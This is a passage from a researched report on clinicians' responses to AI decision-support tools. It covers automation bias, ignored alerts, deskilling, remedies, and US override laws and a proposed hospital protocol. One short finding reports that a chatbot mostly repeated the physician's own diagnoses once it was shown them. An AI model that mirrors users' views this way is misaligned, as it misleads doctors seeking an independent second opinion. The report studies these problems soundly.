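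Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group given accurate advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On participants' first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%. Reasonable alternatives earned half marks, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, so these scores aren't exactly the percentages of correct diagnoses.

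The averages probably understate the effect of flawed advice, because the first group also received correct advice in three cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points.

But automation bias may not explain all of that gap. No group worked without AI, and the comparison group received correct advice on the same cases where the other group received errors. A physician who spotted a bad recommendation and ignored it would still have lacked the help that her counterpart got. The trial therefore shows that physicians do worse with flawed advice than with accurate advice, but not that they do worse with flawed advice than with none.

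### Wrong labels and contrary outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an error that became visible over many patients, whereas Qazi's physicians had to find one within a single case. Their two online experiments included 223 people in total who said they were practising doctors. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

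The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both types.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
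| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, a wrong label led the average physician to withhold a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "low" patients. This lowered each untreated patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, which comes to nearly seven lost recoveries. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to most of the "high" patients and came to believe that it worked.

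The average rating for "low" patients in the first experiment was almost exactly right, so the physicians' mistake was overrating the drug for "high" patients. One possible reason is that physicians who follow a label see less of the evidence against it. The average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. A doctor who always follows an AI's recommendations to treat has the same problem. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still rated the drug at 47.

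The AI can account for the difference in ratings between the two types. But neither experiment included a group without labels, so the results don't show that the AI caused physicians to think a useless drug worked at all. People often make that mistake without AI, especially when most patients would recover anyway.

Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable reading. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Since nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, they may have assumed it had. This is a fair defence of their early judgements but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing whether 60 patients recovered.

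In the first experiment, the researchers also asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable this system had seemed. Neither significantly affected how far physicians followed the labels, so a hospital probably can't solve the problem by giving oversight to physicians who are sceptical of AI.

### Older experiments and what came after

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured how clinicians performed with and without AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points from the unaided baseline, while ordinary predictions with explanations raised it by 4.4.

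In the same year, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects against wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, the grades radiologists use for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In a later and smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. The right-hand columns below cover scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm.

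| Reader's experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right advice | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but the most experienced mammogram readers still did much worse with wrong advice, while the most experienced aneurysm readers did no worse. The aneurysm study, with only 30 readings per group, is too small to conclude that experts are immune. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 residents read text descriptions of breast images. It also found that further training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample was again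 small.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes two more experiments. In one, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so a missing flag can mislead readers as badly as a false one. In the other, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. Automation bias may partly be a general tendency to trust confident advice. If so, a second doctor who hears the AI's answer before giving an opinion offers little protection.

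#### Evidence from patients

All of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and most included far more wrong suggestions than a tool in clinical use would make. A reader who relies on the AI when 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong will often make errors as a result. The same reliance on a more accurate tool might lead to few errors.

Some evidence comes from real care. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

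The Swedish MASAI trial is more reassuring. It randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Radiologists may have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but AI support improved the screening programme overall.

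### Rejecting good advice

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, as the allergy overrides show. But prescribers who see many useless warnings may stop reading them and dismiss the useful ones too. Frequent overriding does not protect them from bad alerts either. *Black Box Warning* also cites a study in which erroneous prescribing alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

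Sepsis alerts can be even less reliable. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which came with their records software, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88% of them.

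About one sepsis alert in eight was real, so quickly checking each flagged patient is better than dismissing every alert if missing one case is worse than making eight checks. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a nurse could infer very little from the absence of an alert. Staff who see one patient at a time can't work out any of these figures, so they have to guess if the hospital gives them only an override button.

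#### Ignored warnings in Kenya

The best evidence that practitioners wrongly reject AI advice comes from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. They were randomised to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o, which checked their notes during the consultation and showed a red alert when something they had recorded looked wrong or harmful. The officers could ignore the alerts.

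An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified.

A hospital that counted only outright rejections would have reported an override rate of 23%, which might have seemed acceptable. But in at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician followed only part of the advice. This minimum assumes that every full rejection and every full acceptance was unjustified. Some of the clinicians may have had reasons that they didn't write down, and experts who assess a case afterwards don't have patients waiting.

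It is also unclear how much the ignored advice mattered to patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Agweyu and colleagues note that uneven use of the tool may have hidden a benefit, although they think any benefit is probably modest.

#### Doctors who stop asking

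Practitioners can also miss good advice by never looking at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week emergency department trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% of cases over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later.

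Yesil attributes the association with hours on shift to fatigue, which is plausible, but longer hours could also coincide with a busier department or more unfinished work. Doctors also used the tool selectively, with odds of opening it about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation. Closing it may have had little downside, because patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

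Use of AI tools doesn't always decline. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier study of the Kenyan clinics, found that uptake rose between July and September 2024. By the end, 7 of the 16 clinics were using the tool in more than 60% of consultations.

The confidence that lets a senior radiologist dismiss an AI tool's false report of an aneurysm could also lead her to dismiss a correct one. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. To learn whether expertise has both effects, researchers would have to test the same people with both right and wrong advice and report the two results separately.

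### Loss of skill

Practitioners need their own skill to catch a tool's errors, and relying on the tool may erode that skill. The most direct evidence is *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish colonoscopy centres. It measured how often they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI for other procedures to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

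The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never got AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For instance, patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after it became available may have differed from earlier patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some such factors and the association remained, but they could adjust only for factors that had been recorded. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 comment, advises caution about the finding for reasons like these.

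Even if AI caused the drop, endoscopists may have been waiting for the box they were used to seeing around each growth, rather than losing skill. That habit could disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Three months of data can't show which happened.

How much this matters depends on how often doctors have to work without the tool. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A centre where the AI is always running might therefore still benefit overall. The patients at risk would be those treated when the AI fails or by a doctor who has moved to a hospital without it.

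Exposure to AI might also teach practitioners. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) designed a prospective trial in Norway to study both learning and deskilling in endoscopists with different levels of experience. A prospective design suits this question much better than a review of past records.

People who haven't yet acquired a skill face a different risk, that relying on AI will keep them from learning it. Bihorac describes a preprint by Fan and colleagues on fourth-year medical students in China. One AI tool gave students answers on request, while another only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with only questions correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers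 from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. Getting answers from AI therefore taught students less than being questioned did, but apparently no less than working without AI. The result rests on a single case, and 107 of the 496 students are missing from the analysis.

### Tests of remedies

Researchers have tested four main ways to help individual practitioners respond better to wrong AI advice: training them, giving them explanations, showing them signs of the AI's uncertainty, and having them record their own view before seeing the AI's. All the tests below used written cases, stored images or recordings, so nobody yet knows how well these remedies work on a ward.

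#### Training

The 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from bad AI advice. It may have helped, but because every physician took it, the trial could not measure how much. A hospital would be unwise to treat a certificate in AI literacy as proof that its staff can catch AI errors.

#### Explanations

Explanations have done little to help practitioners recognize wrong AI advice. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with biased predictions and 63.9% when image explanations were added, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The explanations could have alerted clinicians to the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted features with no bearing on why someone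 can't breathe, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Explanations of the AI's predictions added little when the AI was mostly helpful. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. Practitioners still have to interpret the highlighted areas themselves, which is much the same work as reading the scan.

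#### Showing uncertainty

Showing practitioners how uncertain AI advice is looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

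Three language models from different families rated the advice, and their ratings determined the colour of the traffic light. That should work well for planted errors, because an error that a researcher inserts into one model's answer won't be in the others. It may work less well for natural mistakes, which several models can share if they learned from similar data. A green light on a wrong answer could then make automation bias worse. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

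#### Recording one's own view first

Many people recommend that practitioners commit to a view before seeing the AI's, as in Kempt and Nagel's rule. Bihorac reports two tests of this, and neither found that it improved accuracy. Everett and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through written cases, with either the AI or the physician giving the first opinion. Scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, but the difference was not significant. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians listen to recorded heart sounds while an AI became gradually less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy, even though an independent view should be most useful when the AI is becoming less reliable.

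Recording a practitioner's view before she sees the AI's advice may still be worthwhile, because it shows what she would have done without the advice. Unlike an override count, this record lets an auditor tell whether the AI changed her mind for better or worse.

However, showing the AI that first view may influence its answer. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from Everett's trial, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given her list, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor who gives a chatbot her diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back. To get an independent one, she has to write her diagnosis down where the chatbot can't read it.

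## Rules and protocols that protect an override

A practitioner may spot a wrong output and follow it anyway because the consequences for her of disagreeing would be too serious. In March 2025 the Associated Press reported the case of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada. His hospital's software flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis and might be unable to get rid of the extra fluid. When he raised this, the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. A doctor who happened to be nearby stepped in, and the patient got a slow infusion instead.

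Hart noticed the error in time, but he didn't have the power to act on it without a more senior person's agreement.

### What deters an override

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described a similar problem to *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023. A sepsis alert appeared for a patient with leukaemia, which can itself cause the blood counts that trigger the alert. Beebe thought it was a false alarm. Hospital rules let her override it only with a doctor's approval, and she said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and he didn't have sepsis.

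These are two nurses' accounts, so they can't show how common such rules are, and Beebe also represented her union at the hospital. Her hospital's rule may be reasonable, because a blood test after every alert does little harm compared with untreated sepsis. A hospital has a much weaker case for requiring a large dose of fluid, which can be dangerous if the alert is wrong.

Sometimes nobody knows who may override a tool. Wells and Park (2026) argue that nurses often have to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. Their report, *AI Comes for Nursing*, was written for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override the software that sets her shifts.

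Making an override difficult can be enough to prevent it. In a 2010 trial by Strom and colleagues, some US clinicians who tried to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic got an alert that almost blocked the order. They dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients.

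Employers can also discourage overrides without forbidding them. If a hospital tells doctors to keep their override rates low, the easiest way to comply is to accept more wrong outputs. Productivity targets have a similar effect. A radiologist who must read 12 scans an hour has five minutes for each, so spending ten extra minutes on a disputed one puts her two scans behind.

### The Right to Override Act

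In October 2025, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), or S. 2997, a bill to protect US practitioners from some of these pressures. It is not law, and LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) showed no action by late August 2026 beyond its referral to the Senate's health committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

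#### Who and what it covers

The bill covers anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including home health aides and doctors who only have admitting privileges at a hospital. It also covers people who decide prior authorisation requests for insurers, so an insurer couldn't punish a reviewer for approving care that its software recommended refusing.

The software it covers includes learned models and tools based on clinical guidelines, so many ordinary drug alerts would count.

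#### What employers would have to do

Every employer that uses such software would need a policy that lets practitioners override it "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to obey the law. A rule that made a night nurse wait for a doctor's permission would probably not meet this requirement. The policy would also have to prohibit the employer from substituting the software's output for a practitioner's judgment, and give staff a way to report wrong or biased outputs.

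Employers would have to tell staff which tools they use and train them in how the tools work, how developers built them, where they may be biased, and when and how to override them. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union, would meet at least quarterly to review all this. Employers would have to consider the committee's findings but would not have to follow them.

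The bill has no exemption for small employers, and its definition of a health care facility includes a school nurse's office. A committee makes less sense for a school with one nurse than for a hospital with dozens of tools. Federal officials could write regulations under the bill, which might make the duties lighter for small employers.

#### Override data

The policy would have to prohibit sharing data on any identifiable practitioner's overrides. The bill doesn't define "sharing". If it means only sharing with outsiders, a manager could still rank her staff by how often they override the software. If it also includes sharing with colleagues, a peer review panel might not be able to examine the cases it needs. The employer could still review how well the software performs.

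The prohibition has two exceptions, for explaining a decision to the patient and for legal cases about malpractice, negligence or any breach of law. A radiologist who rejects a flag may therefore create evidence for a later lawsuit, because a lawyer could show that the software warned her and she ignored it. The bill also explicitly gives her no protection from a negligence claim over an override, so she may feel safer following flags she doubts.

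However, the log could help her if it shows that she had a good reason or that a colleague agreed with her. Keeping logs out of court would also deny evidence to injured patients, including evidence that a hospital's tool produced more false alarms than anyone could check. The bill doesn't require hospitals to log overrides, so a hospital that feared lawsuits could stop collecting the data, but then it couldn't find out whether its staff or its software was usually right.

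#### Retaliation and enforcement

An employer could not punish a practitioner for an override that followed the policy. Punishment includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a bad performance review, a lost promotion or a refusal to let her work from home. Staff who complain or seek help about a tool would have separate protection. That would have mattered to Hart, who raised a concern but didn't override the alert.

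The health department's Office for Civil Rights would enforce the rules on policies, training and committees. The Labor Department would handle retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. A worker who complained to the Labor Department would only have to show that her override contributed to the punishment. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

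A nurse could also sue. A court could award her up to three times her losses, or $5,000 to $20,000 in fixed damages for each punishment, and could give her the job back while the case continued. Employers couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep her out of court. These remedies would make the right more useful to a nurse who can't afford a long dispute, but they would also give employers reason to settle weak claims.

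The more serious problem is that an override qualifies if it is appropriate "in the judgment of the health care professional". Suppose a nurse repeatedly dismisses correct sepsis alerts because she misunderstands the signs of sepsis. Her overrides are honest and within her scope of practice, so the bill appears to protect them. The hospital could be liable for the harm, but moving her to other duties could also be a legal risk. The hospital could argue that it moved her because of poor care rather than her overrides, but in this case they are the same acts.

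### California's AB 2575

Californian legislators tried to solve this problem in a narrower bill, AB 2575, which Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026 with the support of the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Ortega said nurses are in a "double bind" because they get the blame if they follow software that is wrong and risk retaliation if they override it. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

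#### What the final text would have done

The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely on" her override of an AI output or her reliance on one. The protection for reliance covers the other half of the double bind, which the federal bill does not address.

Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written policies. But the employer couldn't have justified a punishment by citing a policy of always accepting the software's output. A hospital could therefore have retrained or disciplined the nurse who misunderstood sepsis, if her poor care was a genuine reason.

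The word "solely" weakened the protection, because an employer that disliked a nurse's overrides could have looked for a second reason, such as lateness. In March, the bill also covered a worker who merely asked to override the technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026), but the final text left this out. Under the final text, Hart might have had no protection.

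#### The bar on blaming the practitioner

AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits by injured patients. In American negligence law, a superseding cause is a later event that relieves whoever made an earlier mistake of liability for the harm. The bill would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a practitioner's failure to override their AI was such a cause.

Suppose a vendor sells an image reader that misses small bleeds, and a radiologist, reassured by the absence of a flag, misses one too. Under the clause, the vendor couldn't have escaped liability by pointing out that she failed to correct its software, but it could still have argued that she shared the fault or that it had warned the hospital about small bleeds. The clause wouldn't have cleared the radiologist, and it didn't apply to malpractice suits against practitioners. It would have stopped the vendor and the hospital from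 using her mistake as a complete defence, giving both a reason to make the tool safer.

#### Objections and replies

A coalition of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and doctors opposed the bill. It included the California Medical Association, perhaps because many doctors run practices and employ the nurses the bill would have protected.

The main objection was that hospitals would be unable to deal with bad overrides. The California Hospital Association argued in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to senators dated 18 August, that workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override software, and that a hospital could be liable for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. Ortega replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care. The bill's final text supports her, since it lets the employer show that it acted for another reason. But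 managers with good grounds for discipline might have hesitated if they expected to defend the decision to a state agency.

After the veto, the California Hospital Association's bill tracker, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, still described the bill as forbidding adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That is true only if the override is the hospital's sole reason for acting. The rule would have been sensible, because harm alone is poor evidence of a bad decision. For example, if 97% of an AI tool's flags are wrong, a radiologist who rejects them will eventually reject a correct one.

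Opponents also argued in April that the bill was too broad and would burden basic drug alerts and clinical scoring tools that had worked for years, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). At that stage, the bill would have required hospitals to give staff detailed information about every tool, usually 90 days before using it. The final text covered only AI and contained no disclosure duties. These changes met the objection, but nurses would have had a right to disagree with a tool even though the bill didn't require hospitals to tell them how it worked.

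Cost was another objection. Capitol Weekly reports that the state's public health department expected to spend $1.8–3.6 million a year and the Labor Commissioner's office $3–7 million. Together that is at most about 27 cents a year per Californian. Those estimates exclude hospitals' own costs and were made before legislators removed the disclosure duties, so the final version would probably have cost the state less. David Simon of the hospital association argued that hospitals need the savings from AI because of federal health cuts, and a 2023 economic analysis estimated possible savings of 5–10% of US health spending. The final bill wouldn't have banned any AI tool, and it would have reduced the savings mainly where they depended on staff not disagreeing with the tool.

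#### The veto

The bill failed in the Senate on 28 August, when 18 of the 40 senators voted for it, 10 voted against and 12 did not vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). The Senate allowed a second vote and passed an amended version three days later.

Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The drafters had tried to prevent this by having the Commissioner decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. These questions are hard to separate. If a hospital claims that it disciplined a nurse for unsafe care, someone with some clinical knowledge has to judge whether that claim is plausible. Legislators could have had a nursing or medical board advise the Commissioner.

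In his message, Newsom doesn't mention the clause about blaming practitioners for failing to override an AI tool. Courts would apply that clause without the Labor Commissioner, so his stated objection isn't a reason against passing it separately.

#### What California enacted instead

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. It requires health facilities and medical practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a practitioner can exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). It also bars them from letting AI perform any clinical function on its own if the law reserves that function for licensed people. A hospital that let software clear head scans with no radiologist would probably break that rule.

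National Nurses United urged Newsom to sign both bills in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they wanted that year. But AB 1979 gives a nurse no complaint procedure of her own if her employer punishes her for an override. She could argue that the hospital failed to take reasonable steps, but she would depend on a regulator to act.

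| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 | AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Vetoed | Signed |
| Software | AI and guideline-based tools | AI only | AI only |
| Punishment for an override | Prohibited | Prohibited if the override is the only reason | No specific rule |
| Punishment for relying on the software | No rule | Prohibited if reliance is the only reason | No specific rule |
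| Training and staff committee | Compulsory | No rule | No rule |
| Worker's remedy | Complaint to the Labor Department, or a lawsuit | Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | None of its own |
| "She failed to override it" as a complete defence | No rule | Prohibited | No rule |

### Union contracts

A union contract can protect an override without new legislation. If a hospital agrees that software won't replace nurses' judgment and then disciplines a nurse for overriding an alert, the union can file a grievance. An arbitrator can usually order the hospital to withdraw the punishment. Arbitrators in health care disputes may know more about hospitals than the staff of a general labour agency do.

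In February 2026, nurses at the Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals in New York ended a strike with contracts that included safeguards on AI, according to their union, the New York State Nurses Association. A clause that bans discipline for overrides protects a nurse much more than a promise to discuss new technology with the union. Most American nurses aren't in a union, so they would need legislation or a voluntary policy from their employer. The federal bill would leave stronger contract terms in place.

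### Protocols in health services

Legal protection doesn't give practitioners a procedure for handling a disagreement with an AI tool, and neither do the US guidance and English safety standard that help hospitals manage these tools. The US has no standard procedure even for introducing AI tools into health facilities, according to Capitol Weekly. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance. They want hospitals to have an AI policy, monitor tools after launch and report safety problems confidentially. In England, health organisations that introduce clinical software must follow an NHS safety standard, DCB0160, which requires a clinical safety officer, a log of hazards and a written case that the system is safe.

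Breast screening has a procedure of this kind, though it was designed for disagreements between people. In the English programme, two readers assess each woman's mammograms. If they disagree about whether to recall her for tests, a third reader or a group decides.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) covers a year of double reading with arbitration for 805,206 women. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them. Recalling everyone whom either reader picked would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, sparing many women unnecessary tests. About 9% of the cancers found had been picked out only by the second reader.

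Arbitrators may treat an AI's assessment differently from a colleague's. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI system assessed each mammogram, and radiologists discussed any case that at least one of the three had flagged. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag alone. The radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. They may have dismissed some real cancers, or may have been good at picking out the AI's correct flags.

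### A protocol for the disputed brain bleed

Here is how a hospital might handle the 74-year-old woman on blood thinners whose scan the software flags and the radiologist reads as clear. The time limits are only examples.

1. The radiologist reads the scan and records her finding. Only then does the software show its output.
2. If they disagree, she takes up to five minutes to check that the software had the right patient and a usable scan, and to look again at the spot it marked.
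3. She records the type of disagreement: faulty input, something one of them missed, or a mark that they interpret differently.
4. If she still disagrees, a second radiologist reads the scan within 30 minutes, without knowing who or what raised the question. The woman stays in the department, and any dose of blood thinner due in that time waits.
5. If the second radiologist also sees no bleed, the first signs the scan as clear. If he sees one, or nobody is available in time, the woman stays in hospital for a repeat scan.
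6. The radiologist notes her reason in a sentence, whether she accepted the software's output or rejected it.
7. Every quarter, the hospital compares these records with what happened to the patients.

This protects the radiologist's override because she needs no manager's permission for it. She can't send the woman home if a colleague sees a bleed, but this limit on her authority comes from another practitioner's reading, which is compatible with clinical independence. The hospital should also promise not to discipline anyone for a disagreement handled this way and not to use override rates in appraisals. No trial appears to have tested whether such promises change what practitioners do.

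#### Evidence for the first three steps

Recording one's own view first didn't improve accuracy in experiments, but the audit in the last step depends on it.

Checking the inputs is common sense, and classifying disagreements is useful because they have different causes. If the cause is a wrong scan, for example, staff need to replace the scan rather than get a second opinion. No trial seems to have tested either step, so a hospital should drop the classification if staff start choosing the first option just to get past it.

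#### The second reader

The breast screening figures support a second reading, but screening readers don't have a patient waiting in an emergency department. The invented accuracy figures for the brain-bleed case give a rough idea of the extra work. In 10,000 scans, the software flags 772 that the radiologist reads as clear, and 19 of these show a bleed. A second radiologist as good as the first would find about 17 of the 19, or one for every 45 extra readings, which is seven and a half hours of work at ten minutes a reading. The second radiologist would also wrongly report a bleed in about 30 of the 753 scans without one. In practice, the second radiologist would find fewer than 17 bleeds, because two radiologists tend to miss the same faint ones.

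In another 370 scans, the radiologist reports a bleed that the software didn't flag. The second reader would mostly spare these patients unnecessary treatment by clearing about 347 of the 361 false alarms, but would also wrongly clear about one of the nine real bleeds.

A hospital that did 10,000 head scans a year would need about three second readings a day in total. A large hospital could manage this, but a small one would need to arrange night cover with another hospital. No study supports a limit of 30 minutes in particular. The limit has to be short enough that waiting does little harm and long enough that a colleague can usually meet it.

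Hiding the source of the question responds to the Swedish result. It should keep the second radiologist from discounting or trusting a flag because it came from software. Nobody appears to have tested this for head scans.

#### Writing down a reason

There is good evidence that requiring doctors to give a reason changes what they do. In a 2016 trial by Meeker and colleagues in 47 US primary care practices, some doctors had to write a justification in the patient's record when they prescribed an antibiotic that guidelines advised against. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5%. The rate also fell among doctors without that requirement, from 24% to 13%, so the extra reduction was about seven percentage points.

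The prescriptions in that trial were nearly always wrong. If the software is sometimes wrong, the same pressure will also prevent good overrides. This is why radiologists following the protocol are asked for a reason whether they accept or reject the output, whereas under New Zealand's guidance doctors are asked for more when they disagree. Giving a reason either way takes more time, so a hospital might limit the rule to cases where there was a disagreement at some point.

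#### Audit after launch

An audit by outcome would count how many wrong outputs the radiologists rejected and how many correct ones they accepted. It would have to include some scans on which everyone agreed, because disagreements don't reveal shared mistakes. It would still miss people who went home with a bleed and later went to a different hospital.

The numbers are too small to judge individual radiologists. If ten radiologists shared the 10,000 scans, each would wrongly dismiss about two correct flags a year, and the difference between one and three could easily be luck. The audit is more useful for judging the software, its threshold and the protocol. In a 2012 review of 140 trials, Ivers and colleagues found that giving practitioners feedback on their work improved it by a median of about four percentage points. That gain is worthwhile, but it wouldn't make up for a badly chosen tool.

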